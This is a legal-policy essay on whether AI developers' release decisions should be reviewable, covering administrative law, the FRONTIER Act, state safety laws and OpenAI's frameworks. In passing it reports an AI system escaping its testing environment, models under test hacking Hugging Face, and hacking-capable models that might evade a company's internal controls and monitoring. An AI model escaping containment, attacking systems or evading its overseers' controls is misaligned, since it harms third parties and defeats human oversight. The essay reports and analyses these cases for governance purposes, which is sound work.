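The government's program for testing new models is even harder to challenge. According to Lawfare, a June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

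A company that agrees to a government request may have no final decision to contest under the APA. Judges can treat informal statements as final decisions, and Lin did so with Hegseth's social media post because it told contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately. But a private request to delay a release gives a court much less to examine, and the company may not want to antagonize officials who will test its next model.

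The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, officials would not disclose details of the framework. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored a relevant factor or treated two companies differently. A lawsuit might force the government to produce a record, but only if a company found a decision it could challenge.

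Even the California case depended on the Pentagon choosing to disclose its reasons. According to Lawfare, section 3252 bars judicial review when the government limits disclosure of its determination. The Pentagon instead filed its entire record, including the four-page memo, on the public docket.

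## Why would a private AI developer owe anyone reviewable reasons?

The Pentagon had to defend its finding about Anthropic in two courts because it is a government agency. No court has asked Anthropic, a private company, to defend its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, and there is a good argument that no court should.

An agency has only the power that Congress gives it, and the people it regulates can't opt out. Congress grants that power in broad terms, so courts check the agency's reasons to make sure officials are using it as Congress intended. A company that trains a model uses its own money and staff, not delegated authority, so a court has no grant of power to enforce.

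A company already answers to its customers, who can leave, and to its owners, who can replace the directors. Under the business judgment rule, US courts presume that directors made a decision in good faith, on reasonable information and in the honest belief that it served the company. Unless shareholders overcome that presumption, for example by proving a conflict of interest, judges will not ask whether the decision was wise or well explained.

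People injured by a product can sue for negligence, and a jury then decides whether the company took reasonable care. The company can defend itself with any evidence that its conduct was reasonable, even if nobody there considered it at the time. Negligence law therefore has no equivalent of the *Chenery* principle. A duty to write down reasons could even make companies less careful, because an injured person's lawyer would ask for any frank memo about a model's dangers. Staff who know this may write less, or write with a lawsuit in mind.

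### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. A statement that forty volunteers took part in a trial probably fits that description, but reviewable reasons consist largely of opinions on disputed questions, such as whether a model gives "significant help" to a weapon-maker.

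A California law required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and to plan how to reduce the risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about harmful content, even though they would have shown the assessments only to the state's attorney general, on request. A developer could make the same objection to a law that required it to explain why its model's answers about viruses are not too dangerous.

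Legislators have some ways around any First Amendment limit on making developers explain their decisions. They could require a company to open its files to an outside reviewer who writes the opinion, or make the explanation part of an application for permission. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines licensing rules under which a developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, much as drug companies do. It concludes that courts would probably allow such rules even if the First Amendment protects the development of models or what they produce. If so, the government may find it easier to require approval for a release than a written explanation of one, although the approval rule restricts the company far more.

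### Three replies

The first reason is that most of the people who bear the risk are neither owners nor customers. When the federal bill discussed below was introduced in July, Rep. Erin Houchin, one of its sponsors, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Nobody outside the company had agreed to that risk. The business judgment rule doesn't help the company here, because it governs disputes between directors and their own shareholders.

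Negligence law protects outsiders, but it works badly for very large and unlikely harms. If a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, the expected cost to society is $200 million. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is $50 million. Even a perfectly informed company that cared only about its value would account for just a quarter of the expected harm. Victims would also have to trace an attack to one model's advice, and those killed could not be compensated.

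This argument supports some kind of regulation, but it does not by itself show that developers should have to give reasons. Governments usually deal with pollution by setting a limit, and a factory that stays under the limit does not have to explain itself. Regulators could do the same for AI if they could name a test score above which a model was too dangerous. They can't yet do so for most of these dangers, and the developer has most of the evidence. Asking the developer to justify its judgment is a substitute for the limits regulators can't yet set, and the case for it would weaken as testing improved.

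The second reply is that developers have made promises in their safety frameworks. Governments and customers may rely on these promises, and a company may use them to argue that it needs no further regulation. A promise to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold means little if the company can reach whichever answer it likes, so the promise seems to include an honest attempt to follow the evidence. But on this reply, outsiders are owed only what the company chose to promise. If judges or regulators started holding companies to the details, the safest course for a company would be to make vaguer promises.

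The third reply is that some of these promises now have legal force. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers' safety frameworks. A duty to comply with a framework is not a duty to explain each decision under it, but it gives an enforcer a reason to ask for an explanation, because nobody can tell whether a company followed a policy full of words like "significant" without knowing how the company applied them.

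The replies show that a legislature would have good grounds for requiring reasons, but not that developers already owe them to the public at large. The promise and the statutes create obligations to particular people, such as a state's attorney general, and a reviewer's authority would have to come from the promise or one of the statutes.

### Earlier borrowings

Legislators already require private companies to give reasons in another field. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to companies that host other people's posts. If a company removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the affected user a "clear and specific statement of reasons." The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the law or term it applied, why the content violated it, whether software helped make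 the decision, and how the user can contest it. The user must receive it by the time the restriction takes effect, which makes it harder for the company to invent a reason later.

The EU rule requiring platforms to give users reasons for their decisions is a useful precedent because platforms exercise no government power. The EU imposed the duty because of what platforms can do to their users. However, a platform owes its reasons to a known person who has an account and a specific complaint. A threshold decision differs because an AI release affects millions of people a little and might affect a few of them terribly, and none of them has an individual case with the company.

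American courts have been less receptive. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 requiring large platforms to explain removals. One federal appeals court upheld the Texas law, while another blocked Florida's requirement of a "thorough rationale" for each decision because it would burden the platforms' speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back for a fuller analysis.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) borrowed from English administrative law for a different purpose, reviewing how organizations use machine learning to decide things like who gets credit or housing. Much research had tried to make the models explain their outputs. Cobbe and colleagues thought this missed most of what goes wrong, since the fault may lie in the choice of training data, the purpose of the system or the way staff use its results. English judges reviewing an official's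 decision look at the whole process that led to it, including whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant.

Cobbe and colleagues divided an automated decision into four stages, from commissioning the system to investigating it afterwards, and asked what an organization should record at each stage. They warned against recording everything, because too many documents can overwhelm a reviewer. They also described "unwitting opacity," where staff don't think to record something that later turns out to matter. They said they wanted to adopt the law's approach but not its standards. So a private lender would keep records that allow review, but the reviewer would apply whatever rules already governed lenders.

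Applied to AI developers, this is a modest proposal that avoids much of the objection about delegated power. English law also shows that review does not depend on a formal statement of reasons, since it imposes no general duty to give them. In the weapons example from the first section, a reviewer with good records could see that nobody had considered the virologist's finding, whatever the company later wrote about it. But if no standard establishes that the finding mattered, the reviewer can only report that the company ignored it.

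Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on hard-look review and *Chenery* to discuss governance work that people hand over to AI systems. Like an agency, an advanced AI system may know more than its overseers and drift from its purpose, so Caputo suggests requiring it to give its true reasons too. In one example, an AI system proposes the threshold at which a company must run a full risk evaluation. People give it clear instructions beforehand, and an accountable person may still have to accept or reject its proposal.

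Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and its example involves a person who delegates a task and can take it back. The public never delegated threshold decisions to Anthropic or OpenAI, but the gap in knowledge between the overseer and the overseen does carry over.

### Who could do the reviewing

Courts are the most obvious reviewers, but they may be better suited to reviewing what some other body has decided about a developer. Judges are independent, can order a company to produce documents, and have long experience finding gaps in explanations. However, they can act only when someone sues, and a person worried about a catastrophe that has not happened would struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require. Litigation is also slow, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time a court rules.

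A government agency could employ specialists, demand access and impose penalties without waiting for a lawsuit. The main risk is political, because an official who can reject a company's reasons can use that power to punish the company for something else, as Judge Lin believed the Pentagon had done. Courts could at least review the agency's own decisions under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, unless Congress exempted them.

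Many recent proposals rely on private verifiers that the government licenses. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, supports them because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe. It argues that licensing would create a market that attracts investment and talent to that problem, and that until then evaluators such as METR depend on whatever access they can negotiate. This is a good argument for funding research on testing, but a weaker one for trusting the verifiers' conclusions in the meantime, since they would lack adequate tests too. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, similarly finds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, though outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest.

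This is less of a problem when reviewing a company's reasons. A verifier that cannot prove a model safe can still see that the company relied on one trial and never discussed another that suggested the opposite. But this kind of review also offers less assurance, because a well-reasoned decision can rest on bad tests.

A company can also hire a reviewer by contract, as Anthropic's policy provides for some of its Risk Reports. This needs no statute, can start at once, and raises no First Amendment problem because the government compels nothing. The two sides can agree on any standard, including one close to hard-look review. But the company chooses the reviewer, the questions and how much access to give, and it can usually decline to renew the contract. The reviewer can embarrass the company but can't make it reconsider a decision unless the company agreed to that in advance.

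### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, uses most of these reviewers. It separates compliance (whether a developer followed its safety framework) from adequacy (whether that framework is good enough).

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff, though the company could forbid it to copy documents or take notes. The auditor's report would describe any material departures from the framework and the reasons for them.

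Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, meaning that they gave enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would carry out any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then say whether that response was enough. The bill's penalties cover a failure to respond but do not clearly cover a company that responds and does too little, although later regulations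 could make some corrections mandatory.

The verifier would thus form its own professional opinion of the risk, which is closer to deciding afresh than to hard-look review. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the arrangement for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, so that methods can change as models do. But the central standard, a balance of benefits against catastrophes, is so open-ended that two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and the developer, who picks the verifier, would have some reason to pick the more relaxed one. The government could revoke the license of a verifier whose approved models proved inadequate, but the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves willful misconduct.

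The bill would hold the government to a standard much closer to hard-look review than the one it sets for developers. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a final order would need a written statement of its factual basis and principal reasons. A federal court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or capricious. A developer releasing the same model would have to publish its risk assessments and their results, but would not have to explain how those results led to its decision.

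Even the government would not always have to defend its orders in court right away. The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until a final order followed. The developer could ask for a hearing inside the department, where the secretary would have to show the evidence. June's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted only 19 days, so a provisional order of that length would have ended before any judge could review whether it was reasonable.

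### Reasons written too late

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that without "contemporaneous records and truly independent verification," oversight begins too late. Germer is largely right about the records. Developers and verifiers would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but the bill does not require a developer to write down its reasons when it decides to release a model. If a verifier asked five months later why the company had discounted a worrying test, it could not easily tell whether the staff had their reason at the time or thought of it later.

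The bill's one rule about changes of mind requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. This resembles the requirement in *Fox* that an agency acknowledge a new policy and give good reasons for it, but the company may publish its reasons after the change, and the bill doesn't direct anyone to reject a poor justification. Regulators could fill some of these gaps when they write the minimum requirements for frameworks. Germer's second complaint is harder to assess. Auditors could not have a financial stake in the developer, and verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, but both would still work for a client that pays them and can replace them.

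### ARI's alternative

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the government permanently keep the job of deciding whether frameworks are adequate. Regulators would set minimum standards for every framework, covering five kinds of risk, and would never lower the level of protection. Private verifiers could eventually share the work of checking compliance, which ARI regards as a technical matter. ARI considers adequacy a policy judgment because deciding what is safe enough also shapes the next set of standards.

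| | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance | An auditor the developer hires | Government examiners, later with accredited verifiers |
| Who judges adequacy | A licensed verifier the developer hires, for the largest companies only | The government |
| Test of adequacy | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Minimum federal standards |
| Verifiers' legal protection | Immune except for willful misconduct | Shrinks as the government relies on them more |
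| Emergency orders | Developer must sue, after a final order | Government must ask a court within 72 hours |
| State laws | Blocks new state duties on the same subjects | States may demand more |

ARI does not expect a healthy market of verifiers soon, so government staff would do all the work at first. In a second phase, each company would also choose a verifier for each kind of risk, and in a third, the government would assign it another. Companies would pay into a fund that regulators control, so a verifier's income would depend less on pleasing its client. This plan protects verifiers' independence better than the FRONTIER Act does, but it depends on the government hiring enough specialists and on officials using their power fairly.

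ARI's line between compliance and adequacy would be less clear in practice than on paper. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is a technical matter, but deciding whether the results amount to "significant help" takes the same kind of judgment as setting the threshold, even though it is formally a compliance question too. Neither proposal gives a reviewer clear instructions for such decisions, such as how far to defer to the company's interpretation of its own evidence.

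The blueprint comes closer to requiring reasons in one respect, because each framework would have to explain why the company's tests are sufficient. An examiner could then compare that explanation with what the tests later showed. ARI also wants developers to keep internal records of how far they have automated AI research, with penalties if they don't, but it doesn't propose a similar record for each release decision. If people disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would have to halt until someone resolved the dispute. That default resembles vacatur and would give developers a strong incentive to explain themselves well the first time.

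### Where the bills stand

ARI's blueprint is a proposal to lawmakers, not a bill. The FRONTIER Act was introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

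The idea has support in the industry. In September, OpenAI backed mandatory independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Senators were also working on legislation that month. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that members of both parties might soon introduce a safety bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

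The FRONTIER Act would also replace some state law. Its sponsors aimed its limits on state law at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

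## Without a governing statute, which factors would a developer have to consider?

A court applying *State Farm* reads the statute to learn which factors an agency had to weigh and which it had to ignore. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other law that tells AI developers what to weigh before a release. A reviewer would need to take the factors from another source, such as the developer's own safety framework, state law, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, or common industry practice.

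### The developer's own list

A framework is the most specific of these. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity, for example, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's top leadership then accepts or rejects the group's advice. The group must base its assessment on four things:

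- how capable the model is;
- how severe harm could come about;
- which safeguards are in place and how well they work;
- how much risk other companies' models already create.

A reviewer could apply the *State Farm* test to this list almost unchanged. If the group approved a release without considering how the safeguards held up under attack, it would have ignored a factor that the company considered necessary. The list does not include revenue or a rival's launch date, so a reviewer could also object to a decision that rested on either.

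But OpenAI chose what to leave out of its framework. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that might help someone kill two hundred people falls outside that definition, although OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability and moved it to other policies. A reviewer who took every factor from the framework could not fault OpenAI for ignoring either danger.

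### Holding a developer to its own rules

Agencies also write rules for themselves, and courts make them follow those rules. This principle is named after *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, who faced deportation, had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay. The Attorney General's regulations told the Board to use its own discretion. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had already circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, including Accardi. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that Accardi should have a chance to prove this, because the Attorney General could not dictate the Board's decision while the regulations stood. Accardi eventually lost because a trial judge believed the Board members' testimony that they had decided for themselves.

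Similarly, if a developer's chief executive promised customers a launch date before the Safety Advisory Group had met, a reviewer could ask whether the group had really assessed the safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group, so the principle would protect only the group's freedom to give honest advice.

The Attorney General could have avoided the rule by changing the regulations, but changing a binding regulation usually requires public notice and comment, which takes months or years. A developer can publish a new framework one day and release a model the next. California's SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change but gives them 30 days to publish the justification, so it may appear after the release. A statute or contract could prevent developers from changing the standard just before a release by requiring each release to be judged under the framework in force when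 testing began.

A developer may also leave a rule in place and depart from it. OpenAI's framework has a higher level, "Critical," for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. For such a model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, Astra. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

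Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

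OpenAI could argue that the controls it adopted in August met the Critical standard its rule called for, or that the rule applied only once the company was sure about Astra's abilities. Either argument might be right, but neither appears in the three posts, and neither does the duty to halt. An agency that had continued its work under such a rule would have to explain how it had complied.

### How much the frameworks promise

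The *Accardi* principle is useful only if the rules are definite enough to break. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, examined this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

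Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a framework combining the best score any company earned on each criterion would score 54 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best scores combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
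| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for dangers they had not already listed. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate." These phrases don't commit a company to act, so a reviewer who relied on the framework alone could not enforce those steps.

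The low scores measure how far written policies fall short of a demanding benchmark, so they do not show that the companies are careless. The benchmark came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's researchers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it writes down, that they scored whether a commitment existed and not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgment. Some frameworks have also changed since, including Anthropic's. The 54 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because it counts only commitments that at least one company had already made. A reviewer could reasonably ask a company why it had not made a commitment that a direct competitor had found practical.

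### Who decides what an ambiguous framework means?

A dispute over a framework's wording arose a month after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that the coding model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

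At that level, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against outsiders who misuse the model. It also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment," because a model skilled at hacking might get around the company's own controls. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by going ahead without the misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the misalignment safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

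The meaning of the rule mattered because OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for a formal report on those safeguards. The monitoring worked after the fact and could not stop a model while it was acting. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

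The framework sets out each capability in a table, with the risk in one column and the safeguards in the next. The condition about long-range autonomy appears in the risk column. The safeguards column requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment without repeating the condition. OpenAI can argue that the condition still applies because the safeguards exist to address that risk. A second table supports this argument, because it lists a misalignment report as the response to long-range autonomy in a model that is already High. But elsewhere the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy as one argument the company could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, which suggests that weak autonomy helps to satisfy the requirement and does not remove it. The critics have the better reading, though OpenAI's is possible.

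Courts have a method for choosing between such readings when an agency interprets its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Department of Veterans Affairs had granted disability benefits to James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, but refused to backdate them to his first claim in 1982. The result depended on what the department's regulation meant by "relevant" records. An appeals court had accepted the department's reading because it thought the word was ambiguous. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the appeals court had deferred too quickly. A court may accept an agency's reading of its own rule only if:

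- the rule is still genuinely ambiguous after the judge has used every ordinary method of interpretation;
- the agency's reading is reasonable;
- the reading is the agency's official position;
- it draws on the agency's expertise;
- it reflects the agency's "fair and considered judgment," and is not a convenient position for a lawsuit or an unfair surprise.

OpenAI would do well on some of these conditions. Its reading was official and appeared in the system card before the Midas Project's accusation became public. But OpenAI wrote that it had only "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and its solution exempted the model it was releasing, so a judge might doubt that this was a considered judgment. Deciding whether a model has long-range autonomy also takes specialist knowledge, but deciding whether a condition in one column of a table applies to the next column does not.

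*Kisor* also assumes that whoever writes a rule has reason to make it clear, which does not hold for developers. Critics of deference warn that agencies could write vague rules and later interpret them as they please. Justice Elena Kagan replied that agencies want people to comply, which is easier if the rules are clear, and that regulated businesses press them to be precise. A developer writes its framework and also has to obey it, so it has little reason to avoid vagueness. Judges face a similar problem when one side drafts a contract, and they often resolve a real ambiguity against the drafter. That rule would suit safety frameworks better than *Kisor* deference, but cautious companies might respond by promising less.

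A reviewer could also leave the wording aside and examine OpenAI's finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes, including a coding benchmark. The evidence was mixed. The model solved none of one outside firm's multi-stage hacking scenarios. But in the system card, OpenAI described its own hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy," and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work.

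OpenAI could not tell whether the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that it did. It also could not measure long-range autonomy well, but there it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked it. Perhaps the evidence on autonomy was clearer, or the safeguards would have been too burdensome for an unlikely danger, but the card doesn't explain the difference. If an agency left out such an explanation, a court would probably see a gap in its reasoning.

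A similar dispute followed in July, after models that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. OpenAI later said that the first model it had placed at that level was Astra, which was not involved in the hack, so it did not accept their view.

### What the state laws add

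SB 53 makes some factors mandatory. It applies to large developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Each must have a framework describing how it sets thresholds, reviews safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and manages risks from its own internal use of the model, among other subjects. A developer that left internal use out of its framework would break the law even if it thought the risk trivial.

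The law also sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does. It requires more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, so the model that might help someone kill two hundred people would count. The definition of risk determines which evidence matters, as it did in the two rulings on Anthropic.

SB 53 requires thresholds but lets each company decide where to set them and how much risk is too much. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it." The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint would go further by having regulators set minimum standards for every framework.

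A company can also choose which of its documents the law covers. OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI describes its separate *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. The official framework has no equivalent of the *Preparedness Framework*'s rule to halt development at the Critical level, although it does make approval for continued development depend on acceptable risk. An enforcer would therefore have to establish which document bound OpenAI at the time of a release before deciding whether the company had broken it.

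The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If a court thought OpenAI's interpretation of its framework was wrong but reasonable, this exception would probably protect its public statements, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

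The Hugging Face hack showed another gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the hack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to announce it. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

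New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law in its definitions and duties, but the legislature amended it in March 2026 to match that law closely, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, CIO Dive reported. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

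The Illinois law copies the same basic design but also requires developers to hire an independent auditor to examine their compliance every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement begins in 2028, a year after most of the law applies, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Auditors would have to interpret phrases like "sufficiently minimize," so the audits may produce the first outside interpretations of these frameworks, but auditors will still work from rules that the companies wrote.

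### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that covers specified subjects.

Like a statute, the Code lists dangers whether or not a company would have chosen them. One is harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework*, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary for the EU, includes manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release works better than testing it beforehand. A reviewer might disagree, but the company has considered the danger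 and given a reason for its choice, which is what *State Farm* would require.

The Code also restricts how companies write their thresholds. METR quotes a measure that requires risk tiers to be measurable and based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a company can't run out of thresholds as its models improve. The top cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has almost the same wording as the Critical level that Astra reached, so OpenAI may already need a new threshold to satisfy the Code, unless it has added a tier or changed the wording.

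These requirements make the Code the closest substitute for a statute, but each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. Signing is also voluntary, although a company that doesn't sign must meet its duties under the Act another way. An American reviewer could use the Code as a checklist, but could not penalize a company for departing from it unless US law or a contract adopted it.

### What most companies already do

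Common practice could supply some of the factors. In its December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, METR found that all twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Eleven cover protecting a model from theft. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven commit to testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities, so that weak testing doesn't make the model look safer than it is.

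A reviewer could treat a widespread practice as an important aspect of the problem, so that a developer must either adopt it or explain why it didn't. If a developer approved a model after a few casual attempts to get dangerous advice from it, the seven companies that promise more testing would show that more was possible. SB 53 gives this approach some legal support, because it requires a developer to describe how it takes industry best practices into account.

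The METR count records whether a subject appears in a framework, however weak the commitment. A whole industry can also neglect the same thing, as the scores on acceptable risk suggest. Judge Learned Hand addressed this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost coal barges in a storm. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Common practice is therefore more useful to reviewers as a minimum than as proof that a company did enough.

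### Which reasons should not count?

*State Farm* also bars an agency from relying on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, and a statute's wording can settle whether cost is one of them. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not consider cost when setting air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health." In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), it held that the agency had to consider cost, because Congress had told it to regulate power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary." OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm is closer to the wording in *Whitman*. The FRONTIER Act would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, which is closer to the wording in *Michigan*.

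Even under the FRONTIER Act's test, a company's own profit should not count as a benefit that justifies danger to other people. The argument that a careful company must release quickly to keep its influence over less careful rivals is more difficult. It may be sincere, but it supports releasing any model, whatever the tests found. A reviewer could reject it as unrelated to the danger of the model under review, just as the Supreme Court in *Judulang* rejected a reason unrelated to the merits. The company could still have commercial motives, since the census ruling lets officials have unstated motives if the reason they state is also genuine, but it could not use those motives as its justification.

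Competitor clauses are harder to judge because a rival's release can change the actual danger. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause is narrower than Fortune (2025) reported when it wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

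The case for such a clause is that attackers can choose their tools. If a rival's unprotected model already gives them all the help they need, strict filters on OpenAI's model would stop few attacks and still hinder legitimate users. A reviewer who ignored this would misjudge how much danger the release added.

Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose ten companies each relax their safeguards and raise the total risk by 5 percent, which each considers too little to matter. The total risk ends up 63 percent higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The requirement to stay safer than the rival limits this, but it lets everyone fall to just above the least careful company's level. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. One remedy is to measure against a fixed point. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a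 model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't move the threshold, though it can still lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards.

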